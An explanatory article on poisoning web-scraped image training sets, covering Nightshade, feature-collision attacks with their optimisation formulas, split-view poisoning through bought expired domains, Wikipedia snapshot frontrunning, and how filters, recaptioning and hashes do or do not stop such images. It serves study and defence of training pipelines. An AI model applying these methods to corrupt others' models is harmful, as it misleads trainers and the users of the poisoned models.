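# Imperceptible image changes that poison AI training sets collected from the web

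## What is a poisoned training image?

A poisoned training image is a picture that someone has altered or chosen so that a model trained on it changes in a way they intend. These models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Many of them train on pictures and captions that programs called scrapers copy from the web, so anyone who posts pictures may end up supplying part of a training set.

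*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) altered photographs of dogs captioned "dog" so slightly that they still look like the same dogs, but an image generator's internal description of each came to resemble its description of a cat. A person who checks one of these files sees a dog and a correct caption. A generator trained on enough such files starts to connect the word "dog" with the look of cats, and draws a cat when a user asks for a dog. The pixel changes are called the perturbation. The poisoner is whoever makes and posts such images, and the trainer is whoever collects the data and trains the model.

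### How a network learns from pictures

A network's adjustable numbers are its parameters. During training, software feeds in an image, compares the network's output with the label, and computes a loss, a single number that is large when the output is wrong. Calculus then gives the gradient, which tells for every parameter how the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. The software moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch of images. This is gradient descent. With θ for the parameters, L for the loss and α for the size of the step, each round is

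θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)

This training loop doesn't check whether a label is correct, or whether the network relies on the part of the picture a person would point to. If a faint texture helps predict the label "dog", training adjusts the parameters to use it.

Each layer of the network turns the image into a new list of numbers. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) treats the list that comes just before the final decision as the coordinates of a point in "feature space". In one of the networks attacked in the paper, this list has 2,048 entries. After training, pictures of dogs tend to lie near one another in this space, away from pictures of cats. Distance in feature space can differ greatly from distance in pixels. Sliding a photograph a little to the left changes nearly every pixel value but may hardly move its point in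 feature space. A poisoner looks instead for a tiny change in pixels that moves the point a long way.

### Adjusting pixels while the network stays fixed

To find such a change, the poisoner runs the training machinery in reverse. The parameters stay as they are, and the pixels move. With x for the image and D for the distance in feature space between the altered dog and a chosen picture of a cat, each round is

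x ← x − λ ∇D(x)

where λ is again a step size, and the gradient now tells how the distance would change if each pixel value moved a little. The poisoner also has to keep the dog looking like the same dog. Shan and colleagues therefore minimise D(F(x + δ), F(xᵃ)) subject to ‖δ‖ < p, where F is the part of the generator that computes the features, xᵃ is the cat picture, δ is the perturbation and p is the perturbation budget, the limit on how much the image may change. They run 500 steps per image, which takes about a minute and a half on one graphics card. The method has a lot of room to work in. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 separate values, and small changes to all of them can add up to a long move in feature space.

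The poisoner needs a network to compute the gradient, but the trainer's network is usually inaccessible or does not exist yet, so the poisoner uses a surrogate model instead. A perturbation transfers if it also works on the model that the trainer eventually builds. Studies differ in what they assume the poisoner knows or can access, which affects how widely their results apply. Shafahi and colleagues assume that the poisoner knows the network and its parameters. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, assume that the poisoner knows the network's design, but not its random starting values or the order of the training images. Shan and colleagues assume that the poisoner has only an openly available generator and no access to the trainer's system, although in their first tests that generator is a clean copy of the model under attack.

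### Three kinds of model

A classifier sorts images into a fixed list of labels. It represents each image as a point in feature space, and its final layer divides that space into regions, each with its own label. If a poisoned image has the label "dog" but the features of a cat, training has to either move the boundary between regions or change the features the model computes for the image in order to fit it.

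An image-caption matching model learns from pictures paired with text rather than from a fixed list of labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the best-known one, CLIP, on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which place pictures and sentences in one shared space. Training moves each picture closer to its own caption and further from the other captions in the batch. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, and because every picture is compared with every caption, that gives more than a billion wrong pairings. To use CLIP as a classifier, a user encodes phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the one nearest to the picture. A poisoned pair in the training set shifts which words lie near which pictures.

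*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced a design for models that generate images. An encoder compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, from which a decoder can rebuild nearly the same picture. During training, software adds random noise to the latent, and a second network learns to predict that noise from the noisy latent and the caption. The loss is the squared difference between the real noise and the predicted noise. To make a new picture, the trained model starts from pure noise, removes it in steps guided by the user's prompt, and decodes the resulting latent.

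The encoder matters to a poisoner because the denoising network trains on the encoder's latents, not on pixels. The more the latent of an altered dog image resembles that of a cat, the closer the network comes to training on a cat with the caption "dog". The poisoner chooses the perturbation for its effect on the encoder's output, so that effect can survive compression that Rombach and colleagues intended to discard detail people cannot perceive. The poisoner also benefits because trainers prepare the encoder first and then leave it unchanged. *SDXL* (2023), which presents a later version of the open generator Stable Diffusion, describes its latent space as fixed in advance. However, the same paper introduces a newly trained encoder, so a perturbation computed on the older encoder has to transfer to the new one.

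Latent diffusion is still the standard design for large generators, including the Seedream and FLUX families, according to *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Du and colleagues, 2026). Models that work directly on pixels, without an encoder, are now catching up. In a matched comparison, Jiang and colleagues found that training on pixels from the start was slower and gave worse results, so they train on latents first and then convert the model to pixels. A pixel model trained this way would still have learned mostly through an encoder.

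### What counts as imperceptible

One of the two most common ways to express the perturbation budget is the l-infinity norm, which caps the change to any single pixel value. Values run from 0 to 255, so under a budget of 8 a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and every value in the image may change by the full 8. The cap is easy to enforce because the software can clip any value outside its allowed range after each step. Shafahi and colleagues tested a budget of 2, while Geiping and colleagues allowed 8 or 16 and described the result as nearly imperceptible.

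A cap on the change to each pixel is a crude guide to what people notice. Blurring a picture changes its look a lot but its pixel values only a little. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) proposed a measure called LPIPS that compares features instead of pixels. It passes both images through an existing network, takes the squared differences between their features at several layers, weights them, and averages over positions in the image. The weights come from human judgments, of which the team collected 484,000. In the main test, people saw a small patch of an image and two distorted versions, and chose the version closer to the original. To check the results, the team showed other people two patches for a second each and asked whether they were the same.

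Ordinary image networks that had not been fitted to these judgments agreed with people's choices about 69% of the time, against 63% for plain pixel distance. People are only 73.9% consistent with one another on the task, so the networks come fairly close to human consistency. But the test used distortions such as noise, blur, compression and the flaws of image-processing software. It did not include perturbations optimised to mislead a network, which poisoners now use LPIPS to limit. They usually do this by adding a penalty to the quantity they minimise. The penalty is zero while the image stays within a set LPIPS budget and grows once the image exceeds it. Shan and colleagues set the budget at 0.07.

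In practice, "imperceptible" often means that some measure of the change stays below a threshold. Researchers have sometimes also tested whether people can see the changes. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, had 330 people each judge 50 bird photographs as perturbed or not. At an l-infinity budget of 1, the participants mostly missed the change. At 4 a majority spotted it, and at 8 more than 80% did. By that measure, changes at the budgets used in *Witches' Brew* are visible. However, the participants had just looked at examples and knew what to search for, unlike someone skimming a web page.

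Whether people notice the changes evidently depends as much on their pattern as on their size. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants who also knew to look for changes flagged only 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16, and 27.4% at 8. When ten people compared four methods side by side, all at a budget of 16, they picked out 84% of the images from one method and about 30% from each of two others. Both studies used images meant to fool models that were already trained, so their results apply to poisoned images only by analogy.

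*Glaze* (2023), which introduced a tool that alters artworks to stop models from copying an artist's style, measured how much change artists would tolerate. In its survey, 1,156 artists saw pairs of original and altered works. More than 92% were willing to post the altered version at an LPIPS budget of 0.05, and nearly a third were still willing at 0.2, where the changes are easy to see. Some explained that losing their style to a model would be worse. Artists' willingness to post an altered work therefore doesn't show that the changes are invisible.

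### Poisoning, adversarial examples and backdoors

The same optimisation can fool a model that has already finished training. An image altered for that purpose is an adversarial example, and using one is an evasion attack. The attacker must control the model's input at the moment of use, which Shafahi and colleagues point out is often impossible. A retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's messages cannot edit those messages, and someone at a staffed security desk cannot easily wear a disguise. A poisoning attack alters the training data instead, so that the trained model misclassifies an unaltered input. The altered dog image is also an adversarial example, since a clean model would tend to misclassify it. It becomes poison when it enters a training set and the model's parameters change to fit it.

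A backdoor trigger is a pattern, often a small patch, that the poisoner puts in training images and later adds to an input to set off the behaviour the model has learned.

### Clean and dirty labels

The altered dog picture is an example of clean-label poisoning, because it still looks like what its caption describes. Shan and colleagues first tried dirty-label poisoning, in which the picture and caption visibly disagree, by pairing ordinary photographs of cats with captions about dogs. This method requires no optimisation, and visitors to a web page need not see the false caption, because it can be placed in the alternative text that a browser displays only when an image fails to load. But anyone who compares the picture with the caption will notice the mismatch, and an automated filter may detect it too.

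Clean-label poisoning gets past that check, and it also works when the poisoner doesn't write the labels, which is often the case. If the trainer pays people to label scraped pictures, they will label the altered dog "dog", as the poisoner wants. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, also divides backdoor attacks by whether the labels are clean. Clean-label poisoning is harder to achieve because the whole effect has to come through features no one can see.

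### What poisoners want

The narrowest goal is to change one prediction. Geiping and colleagues imagine a security system that classifies luggage, and a poisoner who wants it to pass one particular suitcase as safe. The system works normally on every other bag, so the usual accuracy tests don't reveal the attack. A more ambitious goal is to change a concept, meaning an object or style that people name in captions and prompts. Changing the concept of a dog, for example, affects every user who asks for one. Other poisoners want to make data useless for training. Security researchers call these attacks untargeted or indiscriminate, and *SAGE* (2026) describes their aim as degrading a model's overall performance. *Glaze* falls between these last two goals. It pushes an artist's work towards another style, but artists in its tests also counted it a success when the imitations just came out badly.

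Studies report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the trained model behaves as the poisoner intended, but each defines its trials to suit the attack's goal. Shafahi and colleagues count a success only if the model gives the chosen picture the chosen wrong label. When Shan and colleagues use CLIP as the judge, they count every generated image that CLIP assigns to anything other than the requested concept. The two percentages are not comparable, because a request for a dog that yields a shapeless blur can count as a success in the second study even if the attack was meant to produce a cat.

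Some poisoners are attackers who want a model to fail in a way that benefits them and who depend on nobody noticing. Others are rights holders, such as illustrators, publishers or film studios, who object to the unlicensed use of their work. Rights holders can ask scrapers to stay away, but Shan and colleagues note that compliance is voluntary and can't be reliably verified. They offer *Nightshade* as a deterrent that makes scraping without permission costly.

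An attacker's file may be technically identical to one made by a rights holder, such as an illustrator, but detection affects the two people differently. If a trainer finds and removes the images, the attack fails, while the illustrator succeeds in keeping their work out of the training set.

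## How does an image on a web page end up in a training set?

Suppose someone puts the altered dog photograph on their website with the caption "a dog on a beach". To reach a training set, the picture has to get through a series of automatic steps designed to remove broken files, pornography, ugly pictures and captions that don't fit. These steps discard most of the images they process, but a poisoned image that looks ordinary and has a fitting caption has none of the flaws that most of them check for.

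### From web page to list of addresses

Many large open datasets begin with Common Crawl, an organisation that has archived web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot roughly every month. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) used these snapshots to build a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, parts of which were used to train Stable Diffusion. Their software searched each page's metadata for image tags and kept the address of every image that had alternative text, which became the caption. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) did the same with every snapshot from 2014 to 2022 and collected about 88 billion distinct address-text pairs.

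An image is excluded at this stage if the crawler never visits its page or if it has no alternative text. The poisoner writes the text, so only the crawler's route is left to chance. Changes to the pixels have no effect yet because the software hasn't opened the image.

### Download and resizing

Gadre and colleagues tried to download about 40 billion of the images and received 16.8 billion. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) give some idea of why so many downloads fail. By April 2026, they had tried 372 million addresses from the DataComp list. About 24% returned nothing, mostly because the server refused the request, the file was gone or the domain no longer existed. A poisoner avoids these losses by keeping the website running.

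Oh and colleagues discarded the images at another 35% of the addresses because their shorter side was under 256 pixels. The makers of recent generators often set a higher minimum. It is 384 pixels in the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) and 512 in the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), while *LLaDA-Image* (2026) requires more than about a million pixels in total. These filters remove thumbnails but let through an illustrator's full-size work.

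The software then shrinks large pictures. Gadre and colleagues reduced every image to at most 512 pixels on its longer side and trained their models at 224 pixels. Developers of image generators usually train at low resolution first, then increase it. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training at 256 pixels, then 512, 1,024 and 2,048. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, which can weaken a perturbation.

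### What the filters remove

LAION's strictest filter used CLIP to compare each image with its caption. CLIP turns each into a list of numbers, and the filter scored the pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Schuhmann and colleagues dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, which removed about 90% of 50 billion candidates. The earlier *LAION-400M* (2021) used a cut-off of 0.3, which the team chose by looking at samples.

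This filter can remove dirty-label poison. The altered dog photograph matches its caption, so it should score well if its CLIP features are still those of a dog. However, a perturbation aimed at a generator's encoder may shift CLIP's features too.

Safety filters are less of an obstacle, since a photo of a dog on a beach is unlikely to trigger them. Gadre and colleagues ran one classifier on the captions and another on the images, which together removed about 19% of the downloads. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) was stricter and discarded an image if any one of three detectors flagged it.

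Aubin and colleagues also required images to be at least 512 by 512 pixels and to reach a minimum score from a model that predicts how attractive people will find them. These two rules left about 91 million of the more than 2.8 billion pairs taken from LAION and a similar dataset, COYO. Rules like these probably favour professional illustrations over casual snapshots, so much of the work that rights holders want to protect is more likely than average to pass them.

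Removing duplicates can make poisoning less effective. LAION-5B contained an estimated 700 million duplicate images, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), and trainers now search for near-copies as well as identical files. Aubin and colleagues used a network trained to recognise copies even after cropping, flipping or recolouring, and from each group they kept the version with the highest resolution and aesthetic score. Posting the same poisoned picture a hundred times would add little. If an illustrator perturbs an old drawing, clean copies may already be on other sites. The copy detector would group these with the perturbed version, and the trainers might keep a clean one.

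The Qwen team applies eight filters before training starts. They cover image size, duplicates, safety, CLIP similarity, broken files, wrong rotation, caption length, and abnormally low or high information content. None is designed to detect perturbations. Several teams remove AI-generated images. Tencent's team, which built HunyuanImage 3.0, also dropped every image from sources where AI-generated images were common, so a poisoner who posts on such a site may have all their images there removed at once. The team kept under 45% of its more than 10 billion raw images.

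Some developers have decided against stricter filtering. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) compares two small image generators, one trained on a more strictly filtered version of the other's data. The stricter filter kept 43% of the images, and the resulting model did worse on three of four measures, with a particularly large drop in its ability to draw text. The developers therefore removed only duplicates and AI-generated images, which left about 3 billion of 5 billion, and had flaws such as watermarks described in the captions. A poisoned image is far more likely to get through a pipeline like this than through MONET's.

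### Who writes the caption

The poisoner's caption may not reach the model being trained. Oh and colleagues call it standard practice to have a model that reads images write new, detailed captions. For *Lens* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 captioned about 800 million images. LLaDA-Image's developers had two models write captions from the pictures alone, then had one of them remove captions that mentioned things it could not find in the picture.

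Recaptioning defeats the simplest form of dirty-label poison, since a model that looks at a cat will normally write "cat" whatever the web page claimed. Some of the original text can still get through. MOSS-Image's captioning model received the old caption together with the picture, and training used the old caption one time in five. Recaptioning does not stop the altered dog photograph, because the captioning model will write "dog", as a paid labeller would, unless the perturbation misleads that model too.

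The change matters more to an artist who wants to poison the link between their name and their style. A caption written from the picture alone usually leaves out the artist's name unless the model recognises the work. Tencent's team partly restores such links by using a separate tool to identify characters, landmarks, brands and artworks, then passing the names to the captioning model.

### Licensed and synthetic images

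Some companies don't scrape the open web for training images. Getty Images' public summary of training content lists 479 million images for its generator, all licensed from its own collection and from partners of the Israeli company Bria. A picture on a personal website can't be scraped into that set, so anyone trying to poison it would have to get images into a licensed collection.

Some training sets also include synthetic images. About 13% of MONET's 103.8 million images came from image generators, and the Qwen team adds synthetic data from its third training stage onwards. *Mage-Flow* (2026) adds synthetic samples to a set of about 1.3 billion pairs to cover cases with few real examples, such as rendered text in unusual fonts. This could make rare concepts harder to poison, because a poisoner's images would make up a smaller share of the examples. The HunyuanImage, LongCat-Image and MOSS-Image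 teams instead remove AI-generated images.

It is hard to find out how much the best-known commercial generators depend on scraped images. European Union law requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, including the top 10% of the domains they scraped, as Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains. Enforcement began in August 2026. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by a research group in Ireland, grades the summaries from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. Midjourney received a D and a D+, OpenAI's GPT Images 2.0 a C+ and a D+, and Bria's FIBO a B+ and an A+. The group found no summaries for another 46 models that it believes need one.

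### When the picture changes after listing

LAION-5B and DataComp are lists of image addresses and captions, and don't include the images. Storage costs, privacy and copyright all discourage their makers from distributing the images. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that anyone who wants to use DataComp's pool has to scrape the web again. The lists date from 2022 or earlier, so a picture at a new address can't be added to them. Developers still use them to train new models, including MOSS-Image, and whoever controls a listed address decides what the next downloader receives.

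Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call exploiting this gap split-view poisoning, because the maker of the list and the later trainer see different content at the same address. The easiest way to control that content is to buy a domain that its owner has let expire. In 2022 the team looked up the domains in ten datasets and found that expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, 1.51% in COYO-700M and 6.48% in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought a year's control of at least 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M (roughly 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (roughly 75,000).

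New lists are vulnerable too. COYO-700M came out while Carlini and colleagues were working on the paper, and on the day of its release, a buyer could already have gained control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Collecting the images had taken nearly a year, and some of the domains added early on had lapsed by then.

The attack works only if people still download the images. To check whether they do, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests, answering each with an error message to avoid poisoning anything. Even with strict rules for distinguishing dataset downloads from ordinary web traffic, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

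The buyer of a domain cannot change the captions, which are fixed in the list, but can choose domains whose captions suit the purpose. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on the result. In 60% of trials, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they wanted. Control over the pictures alone can therefore be enough to poison a model, but the experiment is weak evidence about imperceptible changes, since a domain's new owner can swap in an entirely different picture.

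The team also checked whether anyone had already done this by searching for domains that had new owners and now served different images. The only match in one older dataset was a speculator's domain that returned advertisements. They found nothing malicious in a sample of LAION-400M's domains.

Rights holders can change the images a training set collects without buying anything. An illustrator whose portfolio is on a training set's list of image addresses can replace the old files with perturbed versions at the same addresses, and every later download from the list will collect the new files.

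### Edits timed before a snapshot

Some websites, of which Wikipedia is the main example, let anyone make changes but quickly undo the bad ones. Trainers use the copies of Wikipedia that the site publishes twice a month. Carlini and colleagues describe a "frontrunning" attack, in which someone makes a harmful edit just before the copying software reaches the article. Moderators may undo the edit within minutes, but it stays in the published copy.

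An attacker can time an edit because the software goes through articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Using past records, the team could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach an article. From these predictions and data on how fast moderators undo edits, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the articles in English Wikipedia. Estimates for the other languages they studied ranged from under 1% to about 25%. The team made no edits, and expects that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures. The estimates are for articles, which are mostly useful for training language models, but some image datasets also take many of their pictures from Wikipedia.

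### Hashes and delayed snapshots

To defend against split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues propose that the maker of a list publish a cryptographic hash of every image. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one pixel produces a different code. The downloader recomputes each hash and discards any file whose hash differs from the published one.

Rejecting every image that no longer matches its original hash stops the attack completely, but it also discards many harmless images. Researchers compared their 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million images, with what the same addresses returned in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Websites had resized, recompressed or otherwise changed the rest. A perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same after small changes, would save many of these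 images. However, attackers can deliberately fool such hashes, which are also poor at catching imperceptible changes because they are designed to ignore small ones.

Neither kind of hash helps if the image was already poisoned when the list's maker first collected it, because the hash is then computed from the poisoned file, which will pass the check. *Nightshade* is meant to work this way, with someone posting a new poisoned picture and waiting for a crawler to collect it.

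Wikipedia could counter frontrunning by copying articles in random order. Carlini and colleagues calculate that spreading the copying randomly over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of English articles against an edit that moderators undo in 2.5 hours, the average time. The site could also hold each copy back for a day and include any corrections trusted moderators make in that time. Both measures depend on someone noticing the bad edit, and a moderator who compares a perturbed photograph with its caption would see nothing to correct.

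After Carlini and colleagues contacted the makers of the datasets, image hashes were added to six of them, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B, and the most widely used download program gained an option to check the hashes. DataComp has had hashes from the start. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared did not include any. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to how Wikipedia makes its copies.

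Trainers also may not check the hashes that a dataset publishes. Oh and colleagues list the four most common reasons why images were missing from their 2026 download of DataComp, and mismatched hashes are not among them. If they had checked hashes, and if the images had changed as often as those in Conceptual Captions, mismatches would have been one of the most common reasons. They probably accepted whatever each address returned. MONET's makers avoid this problem by supplying each image in the compressed form that a generator trains on. Nobody has to download the originals again, but any image that was already poisoned when the team collected it stays in the set.

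### Of 1,000 posted images, how many reach training?

Published figures allow a rough estimate for one route, in which a picture posted before late 2022 enters DataComp's list and then the training set of a generator built in 2026. The estimate assumes that Common Crawl visited all 1,000 pages and found alternative text on each, because none of these teams gives a rate for that step.

| Step | Share kept | Images left |
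|---|---|---|
| Listed with a caption | assumed | 1,000 |
| Selected for download by Gadre and colleagues | 40 of 88 billion | 455 |
| Downloaded | 16.8 of 40 billion | 191 |
| Passed the safety filters | 13.6 of 16.8 billion | 155 |
| Left after removal of near-copies of test images and a random cut | 12.8 of 13.6 billion | 145 |
| Chosen for the final set, DataComp-1B | 1.4 of 12.8 billion | 16 |
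| Still online and large enough for Oh and colleagues in 2026 | 39.6% | 6 |
| Left after removal of duplicates and AI images, as in *MOSS-Image Technical Report* | 57% | 4 |

About four in every 1,000 images reach the training set. This estimate assumes that the last two rates, which come from different teams, apply one after the other to the images in DataComp-1B. It also treats poisoned images as average, which underestimates how many would get through for a careful poisoner who keeps the website online and posts large, inoffensive pictures that exist nowhere else. Those images would be lost only in the two random cuts and the final selection, so 49 of the 1,000 would get through. If they all passed the final selection too, 444 would.

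The share of image-text pairs kept varies widely between pipelines. MONET kept about 2.2% of the pairs taken from LAION, while MOSS-Image kept about 61% of those taken from LAION's safety-revised successor.

A low survival rate does not by itself reduce the poisoned share of the training set, because the filters remove clean images too. DataComp's filters cut 88 billion images to 1.4 billion. If 1,000 of the original images were poisoned and survived at the average rate, 16 would remain, which is the same share. If 49 survived, the poisoned share would be about three times that of the original list.

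## How can a correctly labelled image teach a wrong association?

A poisoned image that gets through the filters is one correctly labelled picture among many. To do harm, it has to change how the model treats some other picture, which the poisoner may never have altered. Shafahi and colleagues achieved this with a method called feature collision, in an early paper on leaving poisoned images online for scrapers to collect.

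The poisoner first picks a target, the picture they want the trained model to misclassify. Suppose it is a photograph of a fish that they want the model to call a dog. The target stays unaltered and never enters the training set. The poisoner then takes an ordinary photograph of a dog, the base image, and alters its pixels until its features nearly match those of the fish. The altered picture keeps the label "dog".

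### The objective and the two steps

The poisoner looks for the picture x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target, b is the base image, and f gives a picture's features. The first term is the squared distance in feature space between the altered dog and the fish. The second is the squared distance in pixels between the altered dog and the original, and keeping it small makes the two look alike. The number β sets how much the second term counts. Raising it makes the alteration harder to notice but leaves the picture's features further from the fish's.

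The software starts with the unaltered dog and repeats two steps. The forward step is gradient descent on the pixels, using only the first term:

x̂ = x − λ∇‖f(x) − f(t)‖²

The backward step pulls the result towards the original dog:

x ← (x̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ)

This is a weighted average of the two pictures. If λβ is 0.01, each backward step removes about 1% of the accumulated change in every pixel. A pixel that has little effect on the features drifts back to its original value, while the forward step keeps renewing the changes that affect them more. Shafahi and colleagues ran up to 1,000 rounds, stopping early if the features came within 3 units of the target's, the smallest distance between any two of their training pictures.

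### A linear example

A simplified network shows why the changes can be so small. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the network computes a single feature, the weighted sum w·x, in which every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. The target's feature is larger than the base image's by d = 1, and β is 0.25. With δ for the perturbation, the objective becomes

(w·δ − d)² + β‖δ‖²

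In this simple case no repeated steps are necessary. Setting the gradient to zero gives the best perturbation directly:

δ = w d / (‖w‖² + β)

The squared length of w is 10,000 × 0.05² = 25, so each pixel changes by 0.05 / 25.25, or about 0.002, which is half a grey level on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Together these changes close 25 / 25.25 of the gap, or 99%.

Each pixel contributes only about a ten-thousandth of the total, but every contribution has the same sign, because the perturbation raises pixels with positive weights and lowers those with negative ones. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the feature by about 1% of the gap. The number of pixels matters too. With 100 pixels instead of 10,000, each would have to change by about 25 grey levels, and the perturbation would still close only half the gap. (Image files normally store whole grey levels,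 so a real poisoner would change about half the pixels by one level each.)

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) used this reasoning to explain why tiny perturbations fool trained models. The limit on how much each pixel can change doesn't depend on the image's size, but the combined effect of the changes can grow in proportion to the number of pixels.

Real networks, however, are far from linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced straight lines from ordinary images to their adversarial versions and found that the network switched from one linear function to another many times along the way, more often than in a random direction. The formula for δ therefore doesn't apply to real networks, and the poisoner has to recompute the gradient after every step.

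In real networks, a tiny change to an image's pixels can greatly change its features. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) measured this effect when it poisoned a classifier of dogs and fish, a year before Shafahi and colleagues did. The altered pictures moved less than 1% of the average distance between a training picture and the centre of its class when both were measured in pixels, but about the full average distance when both were measured in feature space.

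### How training moves the boundary

With only two classes, the final layer's weighted sum of the features sets a single boundary between dog and fish. The altered dog image starts on the fish side, but it is labelled "dog", so training turns the boundary until the image is on the dog side. The target has almost the same features, so it usually ends up on the dog side too.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) state in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that the attack works if the target is closer to the poisoned image in feature space than the poisoned image is to the decision boundary. Training doesn't correct the target's classification because the target isn't in the training set. The model still classifies most other fish correctly because the training set contains plenty of ordinary fish.

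Shafahi and colleagues compare the process to adversarial training, a defence in which the trainer deliberately adds adversarial examples with their correct labels. Training on the poisoned image makes the model better at recognising images of dogs altered to resemble fish in feature space, but as a side effect, the model misclassifies the real fish.

### One poisoned image among 1,801

To test the method, Shafahi and colleagues used transfer learning, in which a trainer adapts an existing network to a new task. They started with InceptionV3, a network trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. They froze all its layers except the last and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish. The training set held 900 pictures of each animal and one poisoned image. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different target, and the attack always succeeded.

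The retrained models gave the wrong answer with a median confidence of 99.6%. Their accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, too little for a trainer to notice. The decision boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the training data. The success rate stayed at 100% when a perturbation budget of 2 replaced the objective's second term. According to Shafahi and colleagues, the 2017 attack on the same task succeeded 57% of the time with one altered image. It succeeded 77% of the time with two, and with ten it failed on only one of 591 targets.

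Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% success rate is not generally possible with transfer learning. Their final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit. With more weights than examples, training can find values that give every example its label, even an odd one. When they added cats as a third class, the attack still succeeded on all 100 targets they tried, but a third class also adds weights. Someone who trains the same layer on millions of pictures has no guarantee that it will fit them all, and the model might keep misclassifying a single odd picture of a dog.

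Having more weights than examples does not guarantee that the attack will work either. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested several poisoning methods under the same conditions. Their transfer test used CIFAR-10, which contains tiny pictures in ten classes, and a network called ResNet-18, whose final layer would have 5,120 weights for 2,500 training pictures. Feature collision succeeded in only 22% of trials, even with 25 poisoned images and a budget of 8. One likely reason is that each picture is only 32 by 32 pixels. It holds 3,072 values, far fewer than an ordinary photograph, so there are fewer small changes to add up.

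*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in a linear model or a common type of neural network. But the attacker must later add a trigger patch to the input, so the proof doesn't cover an unaltered image of a fish.

### When all the layers train

Feature collision depends on the frozen layers, which keep the altered dog close to the fish in feature space while training moves the decision boundary. If every layer can change, training can instead fit the poisoned image by moving it away from the fish.

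Shafahi and colleagues studied this with a small network and CIFAR-10, using an airplane as the target and an altered frog as the poison. Before retraining, the frog's features matched the airplane's, as intended. After retraining, the boundary between the classes had hardly moved, and the frog's features were again close to those of other frogs. The alteration had exploited flaws in the early layers, which detect simple visual patterns, and training on the correctly labelled frog had repaired those flaws. The attack failed because the airplane's features stayed close to those of other airplanes.

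To make the two harder to separate, the team blended a faint copy of the target into each base image before optimising it:

b ← γt + (1 − γ)b

With γ at 0.3, each poisoned image is a blend of 30% target image and 70% base image. The attack also used about 50 poisoned images, each made from a different base image. To keep the target in its own class, the network has to find features that separate it from all 50, and a network of moderate size often fails to. The decision boundary still hardly moves, but the target's features shift until they lie among those of the poisoned images' class.

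With 50 poisoned dog images, about 60% of attacks on pictures of birds succeeded. For airplanes, the success rate was 53% on randomly chosen targets and 70% on the 50 that the clean model classified with the least confidence. In a further test on one airplane, the team removed one part of the method at a time. The attack failed without the blending, without the optimisation, and when all the poisoned images were made from a single picture of a frog.

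A 30% blend is imperceptible only in a loose sense, because it changes a pixel by 30 grey levels where the two pictures differ by 100. Shafahi and colleagues say people often can't recognise the overlay in pictures this small, but they concede that the poisoned frogs looked less clean than the poisoned dogs. They also suggest placing the target openly in the picture, for example by putting the airplane in the sky behind a frog, or adding Bob to group photos that include Alice so that a model mistakes him for her.

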